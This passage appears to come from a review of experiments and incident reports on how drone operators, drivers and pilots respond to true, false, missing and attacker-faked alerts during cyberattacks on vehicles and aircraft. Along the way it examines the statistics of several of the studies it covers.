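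In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) reported results for 32 officers and eight scenarios. They scored the officer and Sentinel together as a team, based on how desirable the officer's decision was and how long it took, so a quick but wrong decision could still score badly.

An alert alone did not raise the officers' suspicion, but an attack combined with an alert did. Gay's dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, describes the alert as a catalyst for a wider search that may end in suspicion. An officer who searches after a false alert finds nothing wrong and has no reason to suspect anyone, but a search after a true alert turns up something that needs explaining.

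When the Sentinel missed an attack, the officers still became more suspicious. They looked for more information and took longer to respond, and their decisions varied widely. The researchers classed 17.2% of the responses as less desirable and 21.9% as over-reliance. In the false-alert scenarios, they classed 95.3% as highly desirable.

These percentages match 11, 14 and 61 responses out of 64, the total if 32 officers each handled two scenarios of each kind. That fits a design with eight scenarios, one for each combination of attack or no attack, alert or no alert, and low or high stakes. The design is an inference from the percentages, but it is hard to fit them any other way. The next total that works is 128, which would mean four scenarios of each kind per officer. Missing and false alerts would then take up all eight scenarios and leave none for true alerts.

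If the less desirable responses and the over-reliant ones are separate groups, 39 of the 64 responses to missing alerts (61%) were sound, a far smaller share than for false alerts. The figure for over-reliance is rough. If all 64 responses were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 33%, but the real uncertainty is probably greater because each officer gave two responses. The responses also came from just two attacks, and the figure could have been quite different if one of them had been easier to see.

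The meaning of "over-reliance" here depends on the inferred design. An even split would mean, as in the planned drone scenarios, that the Sentinel's silence carried no information. An officer who knew this would have judged only by the truck's behavior. But the officers had only eight scenarios in which to learn it, and Gay and colleagues point out that the military normally trains operators to trust their systems. Giving some weight to silence was a natural mistake, and perhaps not a mistake at all for someone who expected the device to work.

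If all eight scenarios included a Sentinel, the study also could not show that the device made officers miss attacks. That would have required a group that faced the same two attacks with no detector, because some of the 14 over-reliant responses might have come from officers who would have missed the problem anyway.

The 95.3% score for false alerts shows that officers can deal well with them while they are still new, but it doesn't show how officers would respond after dozens. The score seems to conflict with the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, in which false alerts did more harm than missing ones. But the students in that experiment heard 32 false alerts, whereas an officer who got two had little time to grow tired of them.

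### Did suspicion make the officers slower?

The project's own accounts appear to disagree about how suspicion relates to response time. The 2019 article reports that officers who received no alert during an attack grew more suspicious and took longer to respond. *System Aware Cybersecurity* also lists among its early findings that response time increases with suspicion. Gay's dissertation, however, reports a significant negative correlation between the two, which, read literally, means that more suspicious officers responded faster.

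The most likely explanation is that "response time" in the dissertation is a score that rises as officers respond faster. The negative correlation would then mean that more suspicious officers responded more slowly, which would agree with the other two accounts. It would also explain why the dissertation found a direct relationship between response time and performance, since faster officers would have performed better.

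The literal reading could still be right. In *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2017) describe a performance score that measured response quality. They too found that the score fell as suspicion rose and was strongly correlated with response time. If time means seconds and the score ignored speed, then officers who took longer made better decisions, and suspicious officers did worse because they rushed.

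Both patterns could exist in the same data. Missing alerts might make all officers more suspicious and slower to act, while the most suspicious officers within any one scenario still act first. Suspicion could then correlate with slower action across all 256 responses but with faster action within each scenario.

Two of the three accounts explicitly associate suspicion with slower responses, but the conflict remains unresolved because neither the dissertation's abstract nor the article's defines response time. The conflict matters because suspicious operators need a quick way to confirm or rule out an attack if they are slow, but a reason to wait if they are hasty.

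### Does suspicion cause poor responses?

The 2017 paper and the 2019 article both found that more suspicious officers performed worse, but the experiment doesn't show that suspicion harms performance. The researchers varied the attacks and the alerts and measured the suspicion that followed, but they didn't randomly assign officers to different levels of suspicion.

Hard scenarios could produce the same correlation. An attack with no alert arouses more suspicion and is harder to handle than a normal drive with a false alert. Suppose officers rate their suspicion at 2 out of 7 in easy scenarios and 5 out of 7 in hard ones, and handle 95% of the easy scenarios well but only 60% of the hard ones. Over the whole experiment, suspicion would predict poor responses, even if the more suspicious officers within each scenario did as well as everyone else. Struggling with a scenario could also have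 raised the suspicion ratings. If officers gave their ratings after each scenario, those who had struggled might have looked back on it as more suspicious.

One early finding in *System Aware Cybersecurity* was that more suspicious operators both gave more false alarms and missed more attacks. If suspicion had only lowered their criterion, they would have missed fewer attacks, so their *d′* must have fallen. This points towards difficulty as an explanation, since confusing evidence would lower anyone's *d′*, suspicious or not. But suspicion could also lower *d′* by leading the officer to search so much information that the useful part gets lost. The extra false alarms must be few, since at most three responses to false alerts were less than highly desirable.

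A better test would compare officers within the same scenario, or tell a random half of them beforehand that an adversary was active in the area. If the warned officers did worse on the same attacks, suspicion would be a plausible cause. If they did better, the negative correlation in the original experiment probably arose because some scenarios were harder than others.

The Virginia team asked whether the military should prefer more or less suspicious operators, and others have explored measuring suspicion as a trait. *Recognizing Potential Cyberspace Warriors through the Use of Suspicion Propensity Index* (Strang, 2020), a thesis from the Air Force Institute of Technology, is about using such an index to identify people for cyber work. The ground-vehicle results are a poor basis for choosing either way, because they concern how suspicious an officer felt in a given situation, not how suspicious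 that officer generally is. Someone who is rarely suspicious might score well when nothing is wrong but miss an attack. *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security* (Alshammari, 2019), another thesis from the institute, used a literature review, interviews and an experiment, and recommended training operators to detect and respond to attacks.

Kim and colleagues, who planned the later drone experiment, want operators to keep an appropriate level of suspicion even without an alert. This is compatible with the ground-vehicle results if suspicion merely accompanies hard scenarios. An officer who isn't suspicious has no reason to look for an attack the Sentinel has missed, so some suspicion must help. The difficult part is ending the suspicion quickly. Gay and colleagues intend the Sentinel to help operators move through suspicion to the best decision, but it can't do this when it has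 missed the attack.

### Visible and hidden failures in automated cars

Researchers have also used driving simulators to compare attacks that people can't miss with problems that nobody points out. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, put 38 volunteers in a full-sized Ford Focus surrounded by a curved screen, and 37 completed the study. Each took three 12-minute drives, starting with manual driving in a simulated Coventry and switching to automated driving on a motorway. While the car drove itself, they did a printed word search on a clipboard. The researchers told them that they were responsible if the system failed and could take over whenever they liked, but the car never prompted them to do so.

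The car overtook another vehicle twice on each drive. On one drive, the turn-signal indicators did not appear on the displays during one overtake. On another, a ransomware message filled the central touchscreen as the car began to overtake. It addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect their personal data, which they had typed in before the session. A button marked "Pay after my trip" brought the normal screen back. The third drive had no failure. The automated driving worked properly on all three drives.

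| | No failure | Missing turn signals | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who took over | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Drivers who went back to the word search | – | 32 | 24 |

No drivers took over on the drive with no failure. Six took over after the turn signals went missing and nine after the ransomware, or 19% and 27% of the drivers whose driving data were not lost to a software problem. That difference was not statistically significant, but the numbers were so small that a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The ransomware had a clearer effect on attention, because significantly fewer drivers went back to their word search afterwards.

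Only one of the six drivers who took over after the missing turn signals reported noticing that they were missing. The others may have been uneasy about the overtaking manoeuvre or unsure what the car was doing. Counting takeovers as detections would therefore have given six detections, five more than the drivers reported. The same problem could arise with drone operators, since an operator who recalls a drone during a hidden attack may have done so because of the weather.

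Taking over was not obviously the right response, because the car was driving normally and drivers who took control steered less steadily than the automation. After the ransomware message appeared, the median variation in steering angle was 13.8 for drivers who took over and 4.3 for those who didn't. One driver crashed about four seconds after seeing the message and taking the wheel. Drivers who left the automation on but put down the word search to watch the road arguably made the best choice, since they avoided a sudden takeover and were ready if the driving got worse.

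The findings on trust are mixed. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, a 2022 paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that trust fell after both failures, and fell more after the ransomware. But in the 2023 paper, average scores on a questionnaire about trust in the situation didn't differ significantly between the three drives. The drivers who took over reported less trust than those who didn't. Low trust may have led them to take over, but a stressful takeover could also have lowered their trust.

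The comparison with a Sentinel is loose. A ransomware message comes from an attacker who wants to frighten the driver into paying, while an alert comes from a detector meant to help. The missing turn signals imitated a display fault like the one that led to a Tesla recall, and the car had no attack detector to catch it. So the experiment compares an obvious attack with an inconspicuous fault. It shows that people engaged in another task can miss a small change on a display, but it can't show that people rely too much on a detector when it gives no alert.

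Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, studied a hidden failure caused by a cyberattack. Fifty people rode as passengers in a simulated robotaxi on a five-mile route through Coventry. Each took three rides, in varying order. On one, the car changed its route without authorisation and didn't tell them. On another, their tablet froze and showed a demand for payment to resume the trip. After each ride, they rated it on five-point scales.

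| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Normal ride | Unannounced route change | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Willingness to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

Both attacks made every rating worse. (The paper's text and table give different test statistics for trust and privacy, but both report highly significant effects.) The ransomware, which took over the screen, made people feel less safe than the unannounced route change did. But the route change reduced trust almost as much, and the two attacks did not differ significantly in trust or perceived risk.

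That looks inconsistent with the missing turn signals, which hardly anyone reported noticing. The likely reason is that passengers could see the route change through the windscreen. Many were local, they had no word search to do, and they rode the same five miles on each trip, so a wrong turn would have stood out, especially to those who had already taken the normal ride. The study measured only what people said afterwards, so the ratings show that passengers were worried but not what they would have done. The tablet had an SOS function, but Alam and colleagues don't report whether anyone used it. The sample was also young and highly educated, and 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate.

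Another simulator study, *How do drivers respond to vehicle cyberattacks?* by Parker, Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers' responses varied with the severity of the event. This finding and the officers' growing suspicion when their truck came under attack suggest that people don't need an alert when an attack visibly changes what the vehicle does. The operator of a spoofed drone is worse off because nothing on the map looks suspicious.

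## How do pilots respond to true, false, absent and faked warnings?

Airline pilots have more ways to catch an attack than the operator of a spoofed drone does. They can compare several instruments, look out of the window and radio a controller, and they regularly practise handling equipment failures in a simulator. Researchers have still misled many pilots in simulators, sometimes by corrupting one instrument and sometimes by setting off the cockpit's own alarms.

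### A false signal on the approach to Munich

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, recruited 22 male pilots to fly a simulated airliner towards Munich by hand. A cockpit needle points towards a radio beacon on the ground and swings round by 180 degrees when the aircraft passes over it. The pilots had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching the beacon, so the needle should never have swung round.

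One group flew the approach under attack, and the other flew the same route with a working beacon. When pilots in the attacked group were still eight miles from the beacon, the researchers made the needle swing as if the aircraft had just passed over it. A pilot who believed the needle would think they had missed the turn and turn left immediately, about four miles too early. A pilot who doubted it could check other beacons, or descend below the cloud and look at the ground. The researchers wanted the attack to fool about half of the pilots, because an attack that fooled everyone or no one would have left nothing to compare.

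Each pilot flew five times, and two of those flights counted toward the results. On one, when the aircraft was 11 miles from the beacon, an air traffic controller said over the radio that it might be under a cyberattack that could have compromised its systems. The controller cleared the pilot to land and ruled out any further radio contact, so the pilot could not ask questions. The other flight had no warning. The researchers had told the pilots that the experiment was about cockpit design.

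The study used a 2×2 design that varied attack between groups and warning within them. One pilot did not meet the entry requirements, and technical problems spoiled some recordings. That left 21 pilots for the analysis of decisions, 20 for workload and trust, and 19 for gaze.

### Workload, trust and gaze

After each flight, the pilots rated their workload from 0 to 100 and their trust in the aircraft's systems from 1 to 7. An eye tracker recorded where they looked during the 25 seconds after the needle swung, or during the same stretch of the route if it didn't.

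| Average | No attack, no warning | False warning | True warning | Unannounced attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | 24.1 | 37.0 | 41.7 | 48.9 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.49 | – | – | 3.95 |
| Gaze on basic flying instruments | 60% | 39% | – | 35% |
| Gaze on navigation instruments | 27% | 23% | 39% | 47% |

(A dash marks an average that the paper plots on a graph without giving the number.)

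The warning raised workload by about 13 points when nothing was wrong and lowered it by about 7 points when there was an attack. These changes mostly cancel, so the warning's average effect across both conditions (its main effect) was an increase of under 3 points, which was not significant (p = 0.32). But the warning's effect clearly depended on whether there was an attack (a significant interaction, p = 0.002).

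Gontar and colleagues explain the pattern by whether the warning matched the state of the aircraft. A mismatch was either a false warning or an attack without a warning. The averages give a rough estimate of how much attacks and mismatches each contributed. Workload was about 15 points higher on flights with an attack than on those without, and about 10 points higher on flights with a mismatch than on those without.

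The evidence that false warnings add work is stronger than the evidence that true warnings save it. The 13-point rise with false warnings was significant at p = 0.003. The 7-point fall with true warnings had p = 0.049 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.10.

Pilots under attack trusted their systems less than pilots who weren't. The gap was 1.5 points on flights without a warning and was not significant on flights with one. This doesn't show that the warning protected trust, because the interaction between attack and warning was not significant (p = 0.12). A single false warning didn't significantly reduce trust. One warning is too few to produce a cry-wolf effect, and the controller had said only that an attack was possible, so the pilots may not have counted the warning as an error.

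When an attack came without a warning, pilots spent nearly half of their recorded viewing time on the navigation instruments and only about a third on the basic flying instruments, such as speed and altitude. This is a sensible way to investigate a needle that is behaving strangely, but Gontar and colleagues worry that pilots may neglect flying the aircraft. A false warning drew attention away from the flying instruments almost as much, and the effect was still present when recording began three miles after the warning, a distance that takes a minute to fly at 180 knots.

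It is unclear where the pilots with a false warning were looking instead. The shares for flying instruments, navigation instruments and system displays add up to 100% by the paper's definition. System displays would then have received 38% after a false warning and 13% without one, as one might expect from pilots who have just heard that their systems may be compromised. But Gontar and colleagues write that attacks and warnings left no attention for the system displays, so either the definition or that conclusion must be wrong.

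### Did the warning improve decisions?

The researchers counted a decision as correct if the pilot started the turn after the 3.8-mile point and incorrect if the pilot turned too early.

| Correct decisions | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| No attack | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The warning had no main effect on decisions because its benefit and harm were equal. With a warning, three more pilots turned correctly under attack and three fewer did so when there was no attack, so the total was 15 of 21 with or without one.

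Decisions followed the same pattern as workload, but neither difference in decisions was statistically significant. In the group without an attack, three pilots turned correctly on the flight without a warning and too early on the flight with one, and nobody did the reverse. If the warning had no effect, all three changes would go the same way one time in four. The improvement under attack can't be stronger evidence, because it is also a net change of three pilots. Establishing a difference of this size would take a much larger experiment. Workload gave a clearer result because ratings can register smaller changes than scoring each turn as right or wrong.

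The attack itself had a larger effect. Pilots turned too early on 9 of the 20 flights under attack and on 3 of the 22 others (p = 0.04). The p-value is only approximate because the test assumes the 42 flights were independent, but each pilot flew two of them.

The three pilots who turned too early after a false warning had working instruments. Gontar and colleagues suggest that the warning confused them and that flying by hand was already hard work. The wording probably added to the confusion, because a pilot who took it seriously had to doubt every instrument at once. Even the true warning was misleading, because the controller said that the aircraft might be under attack when the attacker had manipulated a beacon on the ground. Pilots said afterwards that they would have liked to know which components were affected and what the consequences might be.

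Pilots could also make the correct turn without recognising an attack. A pilot who thought the beacon was broken and flew on to the right place got the same score as one who suspected sabotage. Gontar and colleagues found that pilots did not consider a cyberattack when they tried to explain the problem.

### Experience, expectation and a spoken warning

Despite random assignment, pilots in the attack group had about 6,060 flight hours on average, compared with about 950 in the other group, and were on average about ten years older. If experience helps, the study understates the harm the attack did. But experienced airline pilots normally fly with an autopilot, so they may be out of practice at following a needle by hand, in which case the study overstates the harm. Comparing flights with and without a warning avoids this problem because the same pilots flew both.

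Those comparisons have a different weakness. Pilots in the attack group saw the false needle swing on two flights along the same route, and some had heard a controller mention a cyberattack before the second flight. Giving some pilots the warning on the first flight and others on the second can't remove what they remembered from the first.

The warning was also spoken by a human controller. Pilots are used to following controllers, so they might have responded differently to an automated alert with the same content. Half of the warnings were false, as in the planned drone scenarios, and Gontar and colleagues say this limitation concerned them most.

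The most important limit on what this experiment shows about missing alerts is that nobody had given the pilots a detector or told them to expect warnings. The paper labels the unannounced attack a "miss", but the 4 correct decisions out of 10 measure how pilots cope unaided. They don't measure the effect of relying on an alert that never comes, as the Air Force officers may have done with their Sentinel.

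### Alarms faked by an attacker

An attacker can also set off an alarm meant for another purpose. If someone on the ground triggers a terrain alarm by transmitting false radar pulses, the alarm is a false alert about terrain, but it may also be the crew's best evidence of an attack.

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, staged two attacks of this kind and one that set off no alarm. The 30 pilots who took part were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been recently. Each made a practice flight and then three flights of about half an hour, each with a different attack. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks on aircraft systems, but not which attacks to expect or when.

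The first target was the collision-avoidance system, which exchanges radio messages with nearby aircraft to predict whether any will come too close. The system first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the other aircraft keeps approaching, the system issues an instruction to climb, descend or hold the current vertical speed, which pilots must obey within seconds. The messages contain no proof of who sent them, so an attacker with suitable equipment could imitate an aircraft that isn't there. In the simulator, the researchers tried to trigger ten alerts per flight with phantom aircraft.

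All but one of the pilots followed the instructions for as long as they left them switched on. On average, they obeyed between four and five before reducing the system to traffic alerts only, although some said that they would normally see one such instruction a year at most. By the end of the flight, 15 pilots had left the system on traffic alerts only, 11 had switched it off and 4 still had it fully on. Three of those four also thought the instructions were false but considered it too risky to turn them off. The fourth didn't know that the simulator allowed it. Six pilots made further evasive manoeuvres of their own, and two returned to the departure airport. (The paper's discussion says that four diverted, but its table of results gives two.)

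The second target was the ground-proximity warning system. It uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing signals off the ground. False return signals can make the ground seem to rise quickly. The researchers triggered the "pull up" alarm at about 500 feet on the approach to Birmingham, where the terrain is mostly flat.

Of the 30 pilots, 20 obeyed the first alarm and climbed away, most reacting within 100 feet of descent. The other 10 ignored it and landed. Pilots are allowed to ignore the alarm below 1,000 feet if they are certain of their position, and 7 of the 10 had recognised it as false. On the second approach, 11 of the 20 pilots who had climbed away switched the system off, 8 landed with the alarm sounding, and 1 climbed away again and then switched the system off before the third approach.

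| Response | Collision-avoidance system | Ground-proximity system |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed at first | 29 | 20 |
| Did not always obey, or ignored the first alarm | 1 | 10 |
| Finished the flight with the system fully on | 4 | 18 |
| Turned it down | 15 | – |
| Switched it off | 11 | 12 |

(Another passage in the paper gives 18 as the number who switched off the ground-proximity system, but that is the number who landed with it on. *Safety vs. Security* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, reports that pilots switched off the attacked system in 38% of cases, which fits the lower figure.)

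### How a faked alarm can cost the crew a working system

An attacker can make a ground-proximity alarm useless without damaging the system's ability to detect rising ground. Suppose the alarm normally sounds on 95% of approaches that come dangerously close to terrain and on 0.1% of safe ones. An alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by 950. If an attacker sets it off on every approach, an alarm leaves the odds unchanged, and the crew can learn nothing from it.

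While the attack lasts, switching the system off removes a distraction and has little downside for the crew. Once the attacker stops transmitting or the aircraft flies out of range, the alarm would be useful again, but with the system off, the crew have no sign that the false alarms have ended. Smith and colleagues' pilots mostly judged the risk acceptable because they knew where they were, the weather was good and there were no mountains. None of the 12 who switched the system off said they would trust it later in the flight.

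A crew that turns down the collision-avoidance system still gets alerts about traffic but no longer gets instructions for avoiding it. If a real aircraft then approaches, the crew have to work out for themselves how to avoid it.

Obeying every alarm also carries risks. The rules require pilots to follow collision-avoidance instructions because even a doubtful one is worth following when the danger is a mid-air collision. An attacker can exploit this by triggering false instructions. Following one takes the aircraft away from the altitude that controllers assigned it, possibly towards real traffic whose own systems then issue instructions. The manoeuvre could also hurt anyone standing in the cabin. Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought that the collision-avoidance attack made the aircraft less safe, compared with 14 for the ground-proximity attack.

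These pilots probably recognised the alarms as false sooner than a crew would on a normal flight, because they had volunteered for a study of cyberattacks. The set-up may also have affected what they did. The simulator ran on two gaming computers with generic controls, and each pilot flew without a co-pilot while the experimenter pressed buttons on request. Twenty-six of the 30 said the set-up limited them at least somewhat, but nearly all said they would do the same in a real aircraft.

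### False alarms on real flights

Airline crews now face similar false alarms near war zones. The enhanced ground-proximity system compares the aircraft's GPS position with a stored terrain map, so a false position can trigger an alarm when the aircraft is far above the ground. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) describes a "pull up" alarm in a Boeing 777 at 32,000 feet over Pakistan.

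These alarms are mostly side effects of regional conflicts. The *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), from OPSGROUP, an association for people who work in international flight operations, attributes nearly all such spoofing to states involved in those conflicts. It found no deliberate attack on a particular civilian aircraft. But spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day by then, up from 300 earlier in the year. The report names false ground-proximity alerts and the resulting "normalization of risk" as the greatest safety concern.

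In July 2024, OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* said that crews were getting used to ignoring terrain warnings they had once always followed. Another OPSGROUP article, *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows*, said that false alerts sometimes came hours after the spoofing and that many crews were disabling the terrain warning system. CANSO's *GNSS Spoofing and Jamming* (2024), a presentation from an association of air traffic control providers, also describes crews switching it off to prevent false alarms.

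Crews have few good choices. The Federal Aviation Administration (2024), the US aviation regulator, says in a presentation that they must either ignore the alerts or carry out the required checklists and evasive manoeuvres. They can't mute the spoken warnings or turn them down. OPSGROUP suggests that crews disable only the look-ahead function at cruising altitude, if the operator has approved the procedure. This adds little risk at 32,000 feet, but the system may still malfunction after GPS reception returns, including on the approach to landing, when crews most need a real terrain alarm.

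False warnings have continued. The RNT Foundation (2025), which campaigns for more robust navigation, reports that a Boeing 737 near Tel Aviv had a false "pull up" alarm in July 2025 after both of its GPS units failed, and that the aircraft then stayed on the ground for a week. Hunt's CNN article, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, describes false terrain warnings on more recent flights around conflict zones, including the Iran war region.

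These reports support the simulator finding that crews may disable a safety system after repeated false alarms. They don't show how often this happens, or whether any crew has missed a real terrain alarm as a result. Almost 2,000 flight crew members replied to the OPSGROUP survey. About 70% of them were very or extremely concerned about the effect of spoofing on safety, but people who had experienced spoofing may have been more likely to reply.

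Collision-avoidance systems also produced false alarms near Washington in early March 2025, instructing crews approaching Reagan National Airport to avoid aircraft that weren't there. A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) reports ten such instructions and three abandoned landings. *FAA investigating series of false midair collision warnings near Reagan airport*, from Straight Arrow News, quotes a controller who warned an approaching crew about alerts with "unknown targets" and told them there was no known traffic between them and the airfield.

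Shepardson (2025), in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, reports that the aviation regulator blamed the false alerts on tests of counter-drone equipment. FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the Secret Service denied testing anything on the day in question. If the regulator was right, the interference was accidental, but crews couldn't have distinguished it from an attack at the time. The alerts came about a month after a mid-air collision near the same airport killed 67 people, so crews had good reason to take a traffic alarm seriously.

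### Attacks that set off no alarm

Smith and colleagues' remaining attack changed the landing system's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down to the runway. It moved the point where the glideslope met the runway about two kilometres further along. The false path kept the normal three-degree angle but was 107 metres too high all the way down, and no alarm sounded.

All 30 pilots eventually noticed a problem. Twenty-six abandoned the first approach, at an average height of 930 feet and a little over a minute before touchdown. The other four could see the runway well enough to correct their height and land. Many said everything had looked normal at first. The problem became obvious when they could see the lights beside the runway, which show whether a plane is too high or too low.

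The attack didn't affect these lights, so they gave the pilots independent evidence. In thick fog, the pilots would have seen them much later, if at all. Several pilots pointed out that a false path ending short of the runway would have been far more dangerous. After the failed approach, most switched to another method: 9 used GPS guidance, 8 used only the landing system's left-right guidance, 6 landed by eye, 2 relied on directions from radar controllers and 1 used a radio beacon. This shows that pilots can recover from an attack without identifying it, as long as they have another way to land.

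Other crews have missed some silent attacks. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Buch and colleagues (2019) inserted several attacks on navigation and flight-management systems into a single flight. The crews noticed most of them.

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested 30 student pilots in a simulated Cessna 172. Seven were beginners without a licence, 14 had a private licence and 9 had a commercial licence or an instructor rating. The researchers left out alarms, GPS backup systems and air traffic control so that the students had to notice the spoofing themselves. Each student flew three scenarios.

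| Flight | False information | Likely mistake | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naples to Fort Myers | Distance, time and course | Flying to a different airport | The moving map still showed the true position |
| Approach to Tampa in bad weather | Speed and course | Heading for the wrong parallel runway | A separate speed indicator and normal engine power |
| Daytona Beach to Ormond Beach | Speed, falling to zero | Treating it as an engine failure | The engine was running normally |

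The beginners took an average of 52.3 seconds to respond, the middle group 46.9 and the most advanced group 42.0. Durieux and colleagues report that experience had a highly significant effect (*F* = 221.90, critical value 7.71), but the critical value for 30 students in three groups should be about 3.35.

Comparing the labels of the three levels (1, 2 and 3) with the three average times reproduces both published numbers exactly. Such a test shows only that the times, around 47, are larger than the labels, around 2. The averages may still reflect a real benefit of experience, but the published test gives no evidence that the ten-second difference is more than chance.

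The researchers also classed each flight as a success, a failure or dangerous. Dangerous flights included very low approaches and steep dives to regain speed. In the third scenario, the aircraft had not actually lost any speed. Outcomes differed significantly with experience (p = 0.005), and Durieux and colleagues conclude that the more experienced students coped better. Those students were also more likely to try the radio when unsure. But students who responded faster didn't always diagnose the problem correctly, and students at every level seem to have first blamed a failed radio or navigation instrument.

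One analyst also looked for signs of cognitive bias in each student's behaviour. Students at all levels tended to look for evidence that confirmed their first explanation. Less experienced students were more often overconfident in the GPS, even though they had not rated their confidence in it higher beforehand than the others had. Durieux and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory, since nobody had validated the method or checked the analyst's judgements.

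The students spent 71% of their viewing time on the main flight display and the course and time readouts. Durieux and colleagues think this agrees with the 60% that Gontar and colleagues found, but the 60% comes from pilots who were not under attack. The figure was 35% in the unannounced attack. The two teams also grouped the instruments differently, so neither 60% nor 35% is a good comparison for the students' 71%.

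Some of the false readings were also unlike real GPS spoofing. An aircraft normally works out its airspeed from air pressure, so a false satellite signal wouldn't make the airspeed reading fall to zero. The third scenario is closer to a corrupted display or a blocked sensor, so the students had some reason to suspect an instrument failure. The first scenario is closer to the drone example, but the researchers couldn't falsify the Cessna's moving map. A student who looked at it could see the aircraft leaving its route, whereas the drone operator's map would show the drone where it should be.

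## How well do drone operators check alerts that are often false?

An operator whose map shows a false position can still locate the drone using its camera. GPS spoofing doesn't affect the video feed, so the camera keeps showing the ground beneath the drone. If the map puts the drone over a harbour but the video shows a housing estate, the reported position is probably false.

In *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018) tested how well people make this comparison when a detector flags drones for them to check and about half of its alerts are false. They call the comparison "human geo-location".

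### How the check works

The operator selects the drone, opens its camera view and looks for something recognisable, such as an unusual road junction, a coastline or an oddly shaped building. They then check whether the map shows the same feature at the drone's reported position. They can also compare directions. If the map shows the drone flying along a road but the road crosses the video at an angle, the drone is not where the map shows it. If the ground has no distinctive features, the operator can send the drone towards a place that has some and look again.

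The check gets easier as a diverted drone moves away from its reported track. Suppose the real drone and the drone on the map start at the same point and cover the same distance *d*, but the real one flies at an angle *θ* to the planned course. The gap between them is then:

gap = 2*d* sin(*θ*/2)

In the experiment, each attack turned the drone 30 to 60 degrees off course. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 300 metres in 15 seconds, so it would be 155 to 300 metres from its reported position by then. A 5-degree diversion would put it only 26 metres away, and the camera might still show mostly the same streets. Zhu and colleagues chose angles far above the smallest difference in direction that people can see, which averages about 1.8 degrees. Their results therefore apply to fairly obvious diversions, not to the slow drift that a careful attacker would use.

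The check also depends on the video being genuine. If an attacker could replace it with a recording of the planned route, the check would fail. Folding the camera away, as the Virginia team did, would make the check impossible.

### The experiment

The 36 participants were aged 19 to 34, and half had little experience of video games. They supervised simulated drones on a screen with a map, a timeline, a message box and a single camera window that showed the drone they had selected. Each worked through a tutorial, practised for 18 minutes and then completed two 18-minute sessions, with the order of the sessions balanced across participants.

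| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 3 | 6 |
| Targets to visit | 6 | 9 |
| True alerts | 3 | 5 |
| False alerts | 3 | 4 |

Participants also had other tasks. When a drone reached a target, they counted road intersections in its video. They also steered the drones around 21 hazard areas that appeared and disappeared at random. The automatic route planner was deliberately imperfect, so participants could improve its routes if they had time.

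An alert named the drone that might be under attack. True alerts came 10 to 20 seconds after the attack began, as if an outside agency had detected it. The participant had to decide whether the attack was real before the drone left the map or the session ended. If they judged it real, they could override the drone's controls and send it home.

The override meant that participants did not have to deal with a spoofed drone failing to reach home when recalled, so the experiment measured only whether they could tell true alerts from false ones.

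### How accurate were the checks?

Participants judged most alerts correctly.

| | Judged an attack | Judged no attack |
|---|---|---|
| True alert | 78% | 22% |
| False alert | 16% | 84% |

These rates give the participants' own sensitivity and criterion, using the formulas from signal detection theory introduced earlier. Since *z*(78%) is 0.77 and *z*(16%) is −0.99:

*d′* = 0.77 − (−0.99) ≈ 1.77

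*c* = −½(0.77 − 0.99) ≈ 0.11

A *d′* of 1.77 is well above guessing but far from perfect. The small positive criterion means that participants leaned slightly towards judging drones safe, but this may be due to chance. A six-point gap between the two success rates would give a p-value of about 0.08 even if all 540 judgements were independent, and they weren't, because each person made 15 of them.

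(The paper calls the 22% its "type one" or false-positive error and the 16% its "type two" or false-negative error. By the usual convention, a false positive means seeing an attack that isn't there, so the labels should be the other way round. They would make sense only if the starting assumption was that every alert is true.)

Some participants were much better than others. In 23 of the 72 sessions, the participant judged every alert correctly, and in another 24 they scored above 80%, which means they made one mistake in six or nine alerts. If every participant had the same 81% chance of judging any alert correctly, only about 15 sessions would have been perfect.

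Zhu and colleagues conclude that people can check unreliable alerts without dedicated training. This conclusion is reasonable, because obeying every alert would have been right only 53% of the time. However, the participants had just finished a tutorial and a practice session, and they knew that checking for attacks was part of the task.

The paper also reports that 12 participants, or 17%, lost at least one drone to an attack. But 12 of the 36 participants would be 33%. The paper may have divided by the 72 sessions instead, which gives 17%. Its breakdown by gaming experience implies that 12 different people lost drones, in which case 33% is the correct figure.

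### When should an operator act on the result?

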